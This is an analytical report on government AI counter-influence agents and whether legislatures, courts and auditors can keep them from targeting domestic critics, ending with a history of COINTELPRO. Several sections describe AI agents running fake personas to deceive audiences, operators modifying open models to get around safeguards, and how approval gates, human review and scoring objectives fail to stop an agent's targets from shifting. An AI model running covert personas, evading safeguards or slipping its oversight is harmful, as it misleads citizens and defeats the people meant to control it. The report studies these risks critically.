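# Can democratic oversight keep government AI counter-influence agents from being used on domestic critics?

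## What government counter-influence agents are and why oversight is at issue

A counter-influence agent is an AI system that finds suspected influence operations and writes or posts messages against them with little human direction. An influence operation is an organised effort to change what an audience believes or does, often by people who hide their identity. Such operations are much older than the internet. During the Second World War, William Joyce, known as Lord Haw-Haw, broadcast Nazi propaganda to Britain in English. In the United States, a body called the Writers' War Board answered such efforts with pro-American material, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Inside America's next information war*.

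The basic tool of online influence operations is the persona, an invented identity that a person or an AI agent runs. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works towards a goal through many steps without a person directing each one. When people ran personas by hand, the results were often modest. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency ran an operation on Twitter in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in *Science*, use the case to illustrate the limits of human labour, which they expect AI to remove. They define a "swarm" as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying their tone, adapt to responses in real time, and work across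 platforms with minimal oversight.

Foreign campaigns have already moved some way in this direction. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that Russian and Iranian operations had used ChatGPT and fake journalist personas to plant propaganda in media outlets. It rated the two campaigns 4 and 5 out of 6 for severity, making them the first it has classed as high-impact (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*).

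A government facing campaigns like these may want agents of its own. Such agents would read posts, pick out the hostile ones and write replies, which is the same work whoever wrote the posts. An agent that can answer a persona run from St Petersburg can also answer a domestic critic, meaning a citizen, resident, journalist, group or opposition politician who lawfully opposes the government's policy. The two uses differ only in the agent's instructions and list of targets, and the government controls both. This is why it matters whether legislatures, courts, auditors and the press can hold such a system to its stated purpose.

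### Detecting, warning and replying

Governments do four rather different things about influence operations, and they do not threaten critics equally.

Detection means finding accounts that act together and working out who runs them. It determines whom later messages will target, though it sends none itself. Schroeder and colleagues want detectors to look for statistically unusual coordination and ignore the content of speech, which would keep officials from ruling on what is true. They also concede that genuine grassroots activity comes in bursts and is hard to distinguish from artificial activity. A protest movement in its first week may therefore look much like a swarm.

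Public warnings carry a more direct risk because they name somebody. In February 2026 the State Department sent Congress a report on foreign information manipulation that identified two American activist groups, Code Pink and the People's Forum. According to Brussels Signal's *US flags alleged China-linked NGOs amid growing influence battle with Beijing* (2026), the department alleged that the groups may have direct or indirect links to Chinese influence operations and had promoted narratives aligned with Beijing's positions. The Washington Times (2026) also reported that many donations to Code Pink come from groups linked to Neville Roy Singham, a Shanghai-based businessman married to one of its founders. Singham says he does not work at the direction of the Chinese Communist Party. The funding is some evidence, but alignment is very weak evidence, since any group that opposes confrontation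 with China will sometimes agree with the Chinese government. Still, a group that officials name in public knows about the accusation and can contest it.

Agents could also reply to critics openly, as government press offices have long done. When a government replies under its own name, readers can discount the message and journalists can count the replies. Agents would make these replies more numerous and more tailored, perhaps enough to drown out a critic, but everyone could still see that they came from the government.

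Replies through personas remove that protection and pose the largest risk to critics. The critic sees what looks like a crowd of fellow citizens who disagree, and so has no reason to complain to a court or a legislator about the government. Schroeder and colleagues describe how a hostile swarm could target a journalist or dissident with thousands of personas, each adapting to the target's responses, so that the target may have left public life before monitors work out that the crowd was artificial. They have malicious operators in mind, but the effect on the target would be the same if a ministry ran the swarm.

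The line between open and hidden replies can blur, because a government can disclose its role and almost nobody may notice. *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (DiResta, 2026) examined seven news-style websites with ties to a Pentagon contractor. The sites did not appear to rely on fake personas for promotion. At least two disclosed US government funding, though not on their social media profiles. Posts from the network's main accounts drew more than 67 million views on X, apparently through paid promotion. Many users were suspicious. Some asked X's chatbot, Grok, to check the claims, and one asked who was paying for the advertisement, but DiResta found only one user who correctly identified the funder.

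### The proposal for labelled defensive agents

Schroeder and colleagues reluctantly make the best-known case for letting AI agents answer influence operations. Their main remedies are continuous detection on platforms, optional tools that let users hide or down-rank suspect posts, stronger proof of where content comes from, and an international network of researchers that would publish verified incident reports. They propose "defensive agents" only for manipulation that the detectors miss. These agents would publish counter-messages with a visible label naming the source and a watermark embedded in the content so that its origin can be checked.

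The article calls this "perhaps the most perilous countermeasure" in its list. In a government's hands, Schroeder and colleagues warn, the same tools could suppress dissent or amplify incumbents. They would therefore consider deployment only under strict and democratically accountable rules, with three conditions as a minimum:

- independent oversight of the agents;
- criteria, open to public audit, for what constitutes a manipulative campaign;
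- clear, unambiguous watermarking of everything the agents publish.

Each condition guards against a different abuse. Public criteria make it harder to reclassify an opposition campaign as manipulation after the fact. Watermarks prevent agents from posing as ordinary people. Oversight is meant to catch a government that announces criteria and watermarks but ignores them. But the article does not say who would appoint the overseers, what records they would see, or whether they could switch an agent off, and settling these questions is most of the practical difficulty. Schroeder and colleagues observe that domestic political elites are often among the most prolific sources of misleading information and may not want to constrain tools that help them.

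There is also a tension in the proposal over when agents should act. Schroeder and colleagues write that defensive AI should intervene only where somebody has detected and verified manipulation, and they prefer precision to volume because agents that flood a platform would drown out the human voices they are meant to protect. Yet they also suggest using the agents proactively, to "inoculate" communities against emerging threats before a campaign takes hold. Officials would then act without a verified campaign, based on their belief that a community is vulnerable and their expectation that a claim will spread there. That standard is much looser, and a nervous government could use it to justify deploying agents before an election.

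### The March 2026 cable and what followed

Current American practice falls short of a fully autonomous agent but includes most of the components. On 30 March 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio signed a cable directing every US embassy and consulate to campaign against foreign propaganda. Gedeon (2026), in *US directs embassies to team up against foreign ‘hostility’*, lists its five goals: countering hostile messaging, expanding access to information, exposing adversary behaviour, elevating local voices who support American interests, and "telling America's story". The cable recommends using X, particularly its Community Notes feature, which lets users attach corrections to posts. Satter (2026), in *Marco Rubio urges US diplomats to use X to fight ‘anti-American propaganda’*, reported for Reuters that the cable also urges diplomats to use other, unspecified AI tools and to coordinate with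 the Pentagon's psychological operations units, which have traditionally tried to sway enemy soldiers.

The instructions mix open and half-hidden methods. American aid must carry "prominent, flag-forward branding", but embassies must also recruit local influencers, academics and community leaders to carry the counter-messages, which Gedeon says makes American-funded narratives feel locally organic. Techdirt's *Remember The "Ministry Of Truth" Freakout?* calls this a covert influence operation by definition. FDD's *Rubio Instructs State Department To Actively Combat Adversarial Information Warfare* (2026) welcomes the cable and points out that little in it is new: the department worked with local influencers against Islamic State, and psychological operations personnel have supported embassies for decades. This precedent does not settle Techdirt's objection, which depends on whether the influencers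 say who pays them. Neither Gedeon nor Satter reports an instruction about such disclosure.

The reported text contains nothing directed at Americans. The State Department told Reuters that it would protect Americans' right to free expression while using "every tool in our diplomatic toolkit", as Satter reported. But X is a single network across countries, so Americans can read posts meant for people in Nairobi or Manila. Embassies cannot fully prevent this spill-over, in which domestic audiences see messages meant for foreign ones.

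The cable also arrived after Washington had cut back its capacity to detect influence campaigns. If the government replies to more posts with less ability to detect campaigns, it will more often reply to the wrong people. The administration had scaled down the offices at the FBI and in the intelligence community that tracked foreign influence, on the grounds that officials had used them to censor Americans. Rubio had closed the State Department's counter-propaganda office for the same stated reason, so the fear that counter-influence tools will be used on domestic critics is not limited to one party. Uren (2026), in *American Diplomats to Fight Propaganda … on X*, doubts that Community Notes can fill the gap in detection. The feature checks individual facts and does not expose campaigns, and a coordinated group can block a note by making opinion look divided.

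In late July Sarah Rogers, the under secretary for public diplomacy, appeared before the Senate as nominee to run the agency that oversees Voice of America. Rogers estimated that China spends about $40 billion a year on propaganda and influence, compared with the agency's $1 billion, and promised to focus on countries without free media. According to IANS's *US vows stronger push against Chinese propaganda* (2026), Rogers also told senators that foreign influence reached into universities and online debates, and that Chinese-linked entities had funded efforts to shape public opinion on artificial intelligence. Intelligence Online's *Influenceurs, décentralisation… la stratégie de contre-propagande de Marco Rubio remodelée* (2026) reported that by October members of Congress were wary of the means the administration was mobilising before the midterm elections, and that the department explained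 its strategy after a request from Congress. The strategy's most prominent features are influencers and decentralisation. Decentralisation may suit diplomacy, but it leaves overseers with many embassies to examine instead of what might have been one office.

The United States has meanwhile withdrawn from agreements with several European countries on identifying and exposing foreign disinformation campaigns, according to The Decoder. Those agreements covered detection and warning, which do not involve placing government replies in citizens' feeds. The European Union has also put direct pressure on a platform by fining X €120 million under its Digital Services Act for deceptive practices.

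### Whether governments need such agents

The argument over need became public in August 2025, when The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* (2025) revealed that US Special Operations Command wanted agents to increase the scale of its influence operations. William Marcellino, a behavioural scientist at the RAND Corporation, defended the idea, saying that groups affiliated with the Chinese state have designed AI systems for "public opinion warfare" and that countering them "likely requires AI at-scale responses". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, replied that offensive and defensive uses are "two sides of the same coin", so a government could use a defensive system exactly as its adversaries use theirs. Khlaaf added that outsiders can easily divert AI agents' behaviour, so an agent might publish things its owners never intended.

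These positions are compatible. Marcellino's claim is about what response foreign campaigns require, and Khlaaf's is about what a government acquires when it responds that way. Schroeder and colleagues in effect partly accept both claims. The dispute is over whether a campaign that works at scale needs an answer at the same scale.

The threat is hard to dismiss. OpenAI's severity ratings of October 2026 make it look more serious than it did in 2025, when Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council called Russia's automated programme "not very good". FDD cites Niger, where Russian operations helped create the conditions in which the government ended its military agreement with Washington, and the United States lost a base worth $280 million. There was also a coup, so it is unclear how much of the outcome was due to propaganda.

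Influence campaigns do not necessarily call for a swarm of government agents in response. The campaigns that OpenAI exposed used fake journalists to get material into media outlets, and editors in that situation need a warning. FDD's own recommendations rely on official accounts and embassy staff who know the country, and it cautions that messages can backfire when audiences perceive them as manipulative. DiResta notes that a Pentagon network of well over 100 accounts, which Twitter and Meta had removed by 2022, drew almost no engagement. The Pentagon's later websites got millions of views, but these apparently came from paid advertising.

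Schroeder and colleagues give another reason to expect honest agents to underperform. Platforms often reward outrage and fear, and a defender who renounces deception and impersonation gives up the methods that make hostile swarms effective. If they are right, a government that fields labelled agents will probably find the results disappointing, and somebody will propose dropping the labels. On present evidence, the case for detection and warning is strong, the case for openly labelled replies is arguable, and the case for personas rests mostly on the fact that adversaries use them.

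### What counts as turning an agent on critics

Several legal terms recur in proposals to control these systems. A mandate is the legal statement of what a programme may do, to whom and for what purpose. A legal firewall is a law that forbids an agency from directing propaganda at its own public. An audit is an examination of a programme's records by someone outside its chain of command. For example, *Countering China* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that agencies had provided over $1 billion for projects against Chinese influence without assessing their overall results. A sunset clause ends a power or body on a set date unless the legislature renews it. All of these depend on the foreign-link test, the rule that decides whether an account or campaign counts as foreign and may therefore be answered.

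A government uses a counter-influence agent on domestic critics when the agent replies to them, or steers others against them, because of what they have lawfully said. It also does so when the agent collects information about critics to shape messages against them, or poses as a member of the public in a domestic political argument. The government need not intend any of this. If a faulty foreign-link test marks a local campaigner as a Russian persona and forty accounts attack the campaigner, the harm is the same as if a minister had ordered it, although the remedy may differ.

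Spill-over alone does not meet this definition. Neither does a minister's signed rebuttal of a newspaper column, or an agent's reply to a foreign persona posing as a citizen, even if real citizens share the persona's opinion. A citizen who repeats a foreign campaign's claim in good faith is a harder case, but is still a domestic critic. An agent may answer the campaign, but once it starts answering the people who agree with the campaign, it is being used on domestic critics. Someone who argues for slower AI development, for instance, does not become a foreign operative because a Chinese-funded group argues for it too. A sound test would require evidence of payment or direction.

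## How a counter-influence agent works, and where its target can shift

A counter-influence agent collects posts, detects coordination among the accounts behind them, judges whether the source is foreign, obtains approval to respond, writes a response, delivers it and measures the effect. Each step takes its input from the one before, so an early mistake can affect what the public sees even if no one makes another. A domestic critic can become a target because the system errs, because someone changes a setting, or because someone in authority orders it.

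The 2025 document from US Special Operations Command is probably the most detailed public account of what a government wants from such a system. The command wanted the technology for military information support operations (MISO), the Pentagon's term for psychological operations. The table lists the requirements The Intercept quoted next to the steps they would serve.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What the command asked for |
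|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect posts | Keywords, languages, lists of accounts | Posts and profiles | Systems that "scrape the information environment"; access to the profiles of people who oppose its messages |
| 2. Detect coordination | Posts, timing, technical data | Groups of accounts that seem to act together | Software to "analyze the situation" |
| 3. Judge whether the source is foreign | Those groups, plus evidence of location, payment and control | A label: foreign, domestic or unknown | "Foreign target audiences" as the aim, but no test |
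| 4. Approve a response | A case file and a proposal | Permission, with a target and an aim | Nothing specific |
| 5. Write it | The aim, the post to answer, a profile of the audience | Draft messages | Messages that fit MISO objectives, and source material to support them |
| 6. Deliver it | Drafts and accounts | Posts and replies | Replies to posts; the ability to "suppress dissenting arguments" |
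| 7. Measure the effect | Views, reactions, surveys or simulations | A score and new instructions | Tests of campaigns on simulated people and whole simulated societies |

### What the command's requirements cover

The document lists technology that the command hoped to buy within five to seven years, so it does not show that anyone has built the system. The command wanted to automate because, it wrote, the online environment "moves too fast" for its personnel to engage an audience adequately. It wrote that a purpose-built program could "control narratives and influence audiences in real time".

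Two of the requirements matter most for critics. The first, to "suppress dissenting arguments", covers any argument against the American position, whether true or false and whoever makes it. The second is access to the "profiles, networks, and systems" of individuals or groups trying to "counter or discredit our messages", which the program would use to write a more targeted message for that person or group. Opposing the command's messages is enough to trigger the profiling, even if the opponent is not foreign, deceptive or part of a campaign. A reporter who exposed one of the command's operations would qualify. The meaning of access to "systems" is unclear, but it could go well beyond reading public posts.

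Dan Lessard, a spokesman for the command, told The Intercept that its internet operations comply with US law and policy and "do not target the American public". He added that Pentagon rules on AI require human oversight and decision-making. Nothing in The Intercept's reporting contradicts the first statement, and the document refers to foreign audiences. But the quoted requirements don't include a component that distinguishes Americans from foreigners, so a contractor could meet them all without building one.

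The list also resembles what the command's rivals have built. According to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), leaked documents suggest that the Chinese company GoLaxy uses generative AI for operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong, mining social media profiles and producing content that adapts in real time.

### Collecting posts and detecting coordination

Kronfeld, Gogawale and colleagues give a clear example of the first step in *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (September 2026). To write answers to pro-Russian claims about the war in Ukraine, they gathered English-language posts from X containing phrases such as "Ukraine war crimes" and grouped about 10,000 of them by similarity. They then picked out accounts that repeatedly posted pro-Russian narratives, and kept those that had many views and were very likely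 to be sincere.

The experiment selected targets by stance and reach, which is reasonable when nobody posts anything. A government using the same filter would select any citizen with a large following who sincerely holds the view in question, and it would rank better-established critics higher.

Adding a single keyword can change what the agent collects, and the person who adds it may have a good reason. If foreign accounts start posting about a farmers' protest, an analyst will want to search for the protest by name, and most of the results will be posts by farmers. The resulting database can do harm before anyone writes a message. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an influence operation, linked to the exiled Iranian opposition group MEK, that scraped more than 500 social media channels to profile people inside Iran. Its operators sorted these people by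 city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history. A government could profile its own opposition in the same way.

The second step is to look for accounts that act together. Meta judges networks by deceptive behaviour and ignores the content they post, according to its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026). In one recent case, operators renamed a set of dormant pages at the same time, just before a campaign. In another, accounts posted identical narratives within a very short time. Meta found generative AI in every influence network the report covers, but still considers behavioural detection effective because technical traces and links between accounts are hard to hide completely.

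Meta applies its rule to both foreign and domestic networks. This makes sense for a company removing fake accounts, but it means a government can't infer nationality from a finding of coordination. Such a finding also doesn't prove that the accounts are fake, since grassroots movements post in bursts too.

Real people also interact with false campaigns. In *Fake Israelis, real danger*, Feuer (2026) tells Israeli readers that they have probably liked or shared posts from foreign influence networks. A detector that starts from known fake accounts and follows likes and shares will then reach those readers.

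### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a detector that sounds accurate can produce mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose an agent scans 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are foreign-run. Its detector catches 90% of the foreign-run accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 900 foreign-run accounts and 9,990 of the other 999,000, so about 8% of its 10,890 flags are correct.

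In general, if *b* is the share of accounts that are foreign-run, *c* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the share of genuine accounts that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are right = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The share of correct flags here depends mostly on the false-flag rate *f*. If the detector caught every foreign account, that share would rise only from 8% to 9%. Cutting *f* from 1% to 0.01% would raise it to about 90%.

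| Foreign-run accounts per million | False-flag rate | Foreign accounts flagged | Genuine accounts flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| 40 | 0.01% | 36 | 100 | 26% |

The last row may be closer to a whole platform. Two Six Technologies' *More sophistication less slop*, a vendor's study, puts the number of inauthentic accounts active on X between 2024 and 2026 at 5,000 to 11,000 each for China and Russia. On a platform with 500 million accounts, a combined total of 20,000 would be 40 per million. The true number may be higher, since a vendor can count only the accounts it finds. An agent that searches only the topics foreign campaigns favour will also encounter a higher share of inauthentic accounts. Even so, if a detector wrongly flags one in 10,000 genuine accounts,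 most of the accounts it flags could still be genuine.

The accuracy of real detectors is largely unknown outside the companies that run them. Meta reports how many accounts it removed from each network, but gives no rate of missed or wrongly flagged accounts. A high removal count doesn't show that a detector is accurate, since a careless one would also remove many accounts.

An average rate would understate the risk to critics, because some groups are falsely flagged more often than others. Activists often look like part of a campaign, while someone who posts holiday photographs almost never does. Suppose 20,000 of the genuine accounts in the example belong to activists, and they receive half of the false flags. The detector then wrongly flags 4,995 activists, about one in four, while its overall false-flag rate is still 1%.

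### Judging whether the source is foreign

The evidence at this step includes internet addresses, phone numbers, payment records, language and links to known operators. Foreign campaigns try hard to falsify most of it. One Iranian network that Meta removed used only American and Canadian internet addresses. Its personas posed as activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as San Diego and Atlanta, and posted about immigration, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and their dislike of Republicans. Their Instagram accounts had about 79,400 followers.

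An official who saw only the posts would have thought these accounts belonged to American liberals. After a few such cases, the same official may start to mistake actual American liberals for Iranians, which is the more dangerous error here.

Location can also make a foreign operation look domestic. Meta traced another network to freelancers in France and Spain, who were probably working for Russian clients and whose audiences included people in France. The French part would count as domestic based on where the operators were, but as foreign based on who was probably paying them. Language, once a rough clue to an operation's origin, is becoming less useful. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel struggles to counter AI-powered foreign disinformation campaigns* describes foreign operations as now fluent in Hebrew.

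Fake accounts can also be domestic. Ettinger (2026), in *Ben-Gvir’s secret online army?*, reports that the watchdog FakeReporter found more than 100 AI-generated profiles posing as Israelis. They amplified messages from Otzma Yehudit, the far-right party of Itamar Ben-Gvir, and attacked both its rivals and its allies. A coordination detector would flag such profiles whether a party volunteer, a contractor or a foreign service ran them.

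Anthropic investigated a Bangladeshi operation whose invented news favoured the Awami League and partly matched Indian interests. It found a single operator in Bangladesh and no evidence that any state directed or paid for it. Anthropic could examine the operator's instructions to its model, which are far better evidence than the posts alone. Most governments will not have that evidence when they need to decide who is behind an operation, so "unknown" will often be the correct label.

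The important setting is therefore how the agent treats unknowns. If it must leave them alone, it will miss some foreign campaigns. If it may treat them as foreign above a certain score, an official can bring in many more citizens by lowering that threshold, without changing the list of targets. An official could also loosen the wording of the foreign-link test from "run from abroad" to "linked to" or "aligned with" a foreign campaign. More simply, a minister can assert that a protest has foreign backing and order staff to record it that way.

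### Approving the response

Lessard's assurance about human decision-making applies at this step, but its value depends on what the human approves. If an official spent five minutes on each of the 10,890 flags in the example, the review would take about 900 hours, or nearly 23 working weeks. An agency that wants replies in real time will not wait that long, so officials will probably approve whole campaigns, or whole categories of campaign, and let the agent choose the accounts. An official may then approve action against a real Russian operation of 400 accounts without learning that 30 of them belong to citizens.

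Software can check individual actions faster. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, August 2026) describes a simulator in which AI agents run influence campaigns on an artificial social network. An agent proposes one action at a time. Before anything appears on the network, a controller checks the proposal against the agent's permissions, the phase of the campaign, what the account can see and the limits of the study. A "manager" agent gives the others private guidance but cannot post.

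A government could build the same gate into a real system and block every reply to an account without a "foreign" label. That would stop an agent from shifting its target to critics on its own. But it would not catch a wrong label, because the gate checks the label without investigating the account, and it would not stop an official from changing the permissions.

Human review has a similar limit when the order itself is improper. The MEK-linked operation had a committee that approved content and a formal review that ran from correctors up to managers. Reviewers in such an organisation make sure messages follow the leadership's line. A ministry that had decided to attack its critics could review its messages just as carefully.

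### Writing the messages

For the writing step, Kronfeld and colleagues first combined 13 rhetorical techniques with 10 writing styles to produce 390 answers to three pro-Russian claims. Five political science students then compared the answers in pairs. Repetition in an emotional style ranked highest for persuasiveness, fear-mongering in an empathetic style for stirring emotion, and card stacking (presenting only the facts that favour one side) with metaphors for making people want to share a message. These are classic propaganda techniques, and a system that picks techniques by measured success will tend to select them.

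The researchers then used AI agents to improve the messages for 20 narratives. For each narrative, a writing agent produced an answer, and 18 evaluator agents scored it and listed its good and bad points. Each evaluator imitated a real pro-Russian user of X, using a summary of the person's posting history and ten sample posts. Another agent condensed the comments, and a manager agent rewrote the writing agent's instructions. The cycle ran for up to 25 rounds, stopping early after eight without improvement.

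The two human judges who checked the first results complained of unnatural phrasing, incoherent metaphors and misused emojis. After the researchers added instructions on natural language, the judges preferred the refined messages to unrefined ones more than 80% of the time.

In the final test, the simulated pro-Russian users rated how persuasive the original narratives were from 0 to 100. The average was 91 for a narrative alone, 57 when an ordinary AI-written answer accompanied it, and 50 with a refined answer. These ratings came from AI models playing real people, so they are weak evidence of whether the real people would change their minds. The system did not optimise for accuracy, and the researchers did not check the facts in each message.

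Kronfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the architecture works in either direction, since it needs only a target message, a simulated audience and a scoring objective. They withheld the refined instructions and the profiles to limit misuse. A government that wanted to answer a domestic critic could still replace the 18 pro-Russian users with 18 of the critic's supporters, using only their public posts. The command's requirement to test campaigns on "agent-based replicas of individuals and groups" describes much the same method.

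A government would not need a large AI company's cooperation either. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, tested four small models that run on ordinary local hardware. The study used eight personas, each defined by an ideology, a communication style, a tone and an instruction to agree, disagree or stay neutral. The models wrote 11,520 replies to discussions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView and never refused. The choice of persona affected the output more than the choice of model. An operator could change whom such a system argues with, or which side it takes, by editing a line of text.

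Olejnik also compared replies to an original post with replies to a counter-argument. Among the far-left and far-right personas, the share of replies rated extreme rose from 42–64%, depending on the model, for replies to the original post to 69–85% for replies to a counter-argument. One of the four AI models under test did all the rating, so the exact figures should be read with some caution. Olejnik did not measure extremity for milder personas, but if the pattern holds for them, an agent would become harsher when a citizen argues back.

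### Delivering them

An agent can end up targeting domestic critics when it delivers its replies, even if every earlier step has worked. For example, a citizen may join a thread to disagree with the agent's reply to a foreign persona. If the agent's instructions list the accounts it should answer, it doesn't respond to the citizen. If they specify a claim to answer, such as "the new base will poison the water supply", it replies to everyone who makes that claim, and most of them may be local residents. Targeting claims is tempting because foreign operators constantly change accounts. A manager could switch from targeting accounts to targeting claims in the middle of a campaign, believing the change to be a technical improvement.

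In September 2026 The New York Times reported on influence campaigns in which AI agents delivered the messages themselves. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026), American intelligence agencies and outside experts traced the campaigns to state-backed groups in China and Iran and to two private Israeli firms. The operators had modified freely downloadable Chinese models to get around safeguards. US officials said this was one of the first times that agents built on such models had handled every stage of a campaign, from opening accounts to coordinating messages.

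One of the firms was IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. Its agents ran about 1,000 fake accounts that posted about the coming Israeli election, some supporting Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and some opposing him. Maor Sellek, a co-founder, said the company "does not operate influence campaigns" and had used the Chinese model DeepSeek for "defensive research and testing", to learn how people could misuse poorly protected models and to improve detection. He said that IntelEye had bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about 1,000 worked, and that their comments had not increased engagement much.

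Sellek's explanation may be true. Posting on both sides fits an experiment better than a campaign for one candidate, although it would also suit a firm that wanted to show clients what it could do. Either way, the Israelis who read the comments were arguing about their own election with accounts they took for people. Kronfeld and colleagues kept their experiments offline, and Olejnik and colleagues used a simulated network, so research on such agents does not always require a live political debate. IntelEye is a private firm, so its case does not show a government abusing an agent, but it does show that calling an agent "defensive" does little to restrict what it does or whom it reaches.

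Agent-run campaigns are probably still uncommon. Two Six Technologies found that Chinese and Russian operators on X mostly reuse old accounts and have not widely adopted agents to create new ones. Nine in ten of the accounts IntelEye purchased failed, which also suggests that getting accounts to work is harder than getting a model to write. A government has an advantage because it can use official accounts or pay for advertising. It can also hire an influence-for-hire firm. Meta removed more than 1,200 accounts that one unnamed Israeli operation of this kind had probably run for several separate clients. Clusters of automated accounts in that network used AI to write relevant comments under posts from its main accounts.

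### Measuring the effect

The last step gives the agent a score, and the score determines what the agent does next. *IO Factory* shows how this can work. In the simulator, each exposure of a simulated citizen to a post can move that citizen's opinion by

Δ = *p* × *τ* × *u* × *r* × *λ* × *d* × *γ*.

Here *p* is how persuasive an AI judge finds the post, *τ* is the citizen's trust in the source, *u* is how readily that citizen changes opinion, and *r* shrinks with repeated exposure to the same post. The term *λ* sets how fast that kind of opinion moves, *d* is the direction in which the post pushes, and *γ* is the judge's confidence. Because the terms are multiplied, a post has no effect if the citizen has no trust in its source. A system tuned on this formula would learn to post through sources that people trust, which for a distrusted government means sources other than itself.

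Olejnik and colleagues then compare each campaign with an identical run without the campaign's agents:

lift = *q* × [(change with the campaign) − (change without it)].

The sign *q* is +1 if the campaign aims to raise the opinion and −1 if it aims to lower it. In 13 matched pairs of runs, each with 10,000 simulated citizens and 1,000 campaign agents, the lift was 0.130 for trust in Russia and 0.132 for support for eating insects, on a scale from 0 to 10. A separate campaign to lower trust in public institutions had a lift of 0.336. Another run, with 100,000 citizens and 10,000 campaign agents, tested only whether the system could work at that size. Olejnik and colleagues stress that none of these results measure real-world persuasion, because the formula and the AI judge produce the effects. The same system ran all three campaigns, and it could also run one to raise trust in public institutions.

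An agent scored on public trust in institutions gains as much from silencing an accurate critic as from exposing a foreign lie, and the critic is likely to have more influence with the public than a fake account run from St Petersburg. A government might well choose this aim anyway, because it sounds harmless and hostile campaigns do try to erode such trust. A score based on the reach of accounts verified as foreign would give the agent no incentive to silence the critic, though it is harder to compute and would look less impressive in a report to a minister.

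Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council told The Intercept that planners who rely on AI to understand a country will probably hear what they already want to hear. If officials believe that only foreign manipulation could explain opposition to their policy, a simulated audience built on their assumptions may well reproduce that belief, and the agent will then begin its next round of collection with the accounts that lowered its score.

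## Covert personas run by state agencies

State agencies used invented identities long before software could write for them. Staff wrote the letters and posts themselves, so these cases are evidence of how officials behave when they can speak to the public without being recognised, but not of how an AI agent behaves.

A covert persona programme can reach domestic critics in three ways. In ordered misuse, someone in authority tells staff to act against opponents at home. In gradual widening, staff keep adding targets that resemble the existing ones, until the programme covers people nobody would have approved at the start. In spill-over, messages meant for foreigners also reach people at home. A ban on domestic targeting addresses the first directly, does less about the second, because staff can argue that each new target isn't really domestic, and may not apply to the third.

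### How COINTELPRO widened

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) started COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", in August 1956 with the approval of its director, J. Edgar Hoover. The programme targeted the Communist Party of the United States, which the Bureau regarded as a vehicle for Soviet intelligence and propaganda. The concern was genuine. According to the Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976), a staff report for the Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies, the Bureau had evidence that the party had been involved in Soviet espionage until the late 1940s. But Bureau witnesses also said the FBI turned to secret action partly because Supreme Court rulings had made party members almost impossible to prosecute.

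Headquarters approved 2,370 actions in 15 years, or about three a week. Roughly a quarter were propaganda, and 28% were meant to set members of a group, or rival groups, against each other. Many relied on what would now be called personas. The Bureau invented a supporter, "Lester Johnson", who wrote to a militant anti-communist organisation, telephoned it and offered it money. The Bureau used him to get members to distribute fliers against a lawyer running for a judgeship. For at least two years, the Bureau also sent out newsletters attacking the Communist Party in the name of a fictitious "Committee for Expansion of Socialist Thought in America". Agents wrote to a student newspaper's advertisers as "Disgusted Taxpayer and Patron", and to a Klan leader's wife as a "God-fearing klanswoman" who knew of his adultery.

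The Bureau ran five programmes under the name, and four of them spread well beyond the groups in their titles.

| Programme | Years | Whom it reached beyond the named groups |
|---|---|---|
| Communist Party | 1956–71 | Civil rights leaders, and opponents of the House Un-American Activities Committee |
| Socialist Workers Party | 1961–69 | Non-members who sponsored antiwar demonstrations alongside the party |
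| White Hate | 1964–71 | Almost nobody beyond 26 listed Klan and similar organisations |
| Black Nationalist | 1967–71 | The nonviolent Southern Christian Leadership Conference and most black student groups |
| New Left | 1968–71 | Almost every antiwar group, and students protesting against censorship of a college paper |

The decisive change came in March 1960, when headquarters told field offices to prevent communist infiltration of mass organisations, ranging from the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People to a scout troop. At first agents usually warned an organisation's leader about an alleged communist in its ranks, but increasingly they set out to discredit the organisation too. The targets shifted from party members to people allegedly under the party's influence, such as Martin Luther King, and then to people who took positions that communists also supported,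 such as school integration. In the terms of the foreign-link test, the criterion for targeting widened from "works for" to "influenced by" and then to "agrees with".

The Bureau dropped the espionage rationale in its programme against the Socialist Workers Party. The party was hostile to the Communist Party, and the Bureau had no evidence that it spied for anyone. One official called its members "home grown tomatoes". By 1968 nobody at the Bureau could define the New Left except as "more or less an attitude", so field offices could include whomever they liked.

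People approved these operations, and headquarters staff examined the more dangerous proposals with particular care. Asked about anonymous letters meant to break up marriages, the supervisor of the New Left programme testified that the question was what a separation would do to disrupt the New Left, and whether it was worth it. Across the programmes, officials approved or refused proposals mainly on whether they might embarrass the Bureau. This kind of review screens proposals for effectiveness and secrecy.

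The FBI's White Hate programme counts against the view that such programmes inevitably expand to new targets. It began with a list of 17 Klan organisations and nine others, and with few exceptions it kept to that list. The Bureau attributed this to its excellent informants. That may be right, since an agency that knows who belongs to a violent group has less need to guess. But the Church Committee also concluded that much of COINTELPRO rested on an unspoken belief that the FBI should protect the existing social order. Respectable right-wing organisations did not threaten that order, and the Bureau sometimes used them to attack its other targets.

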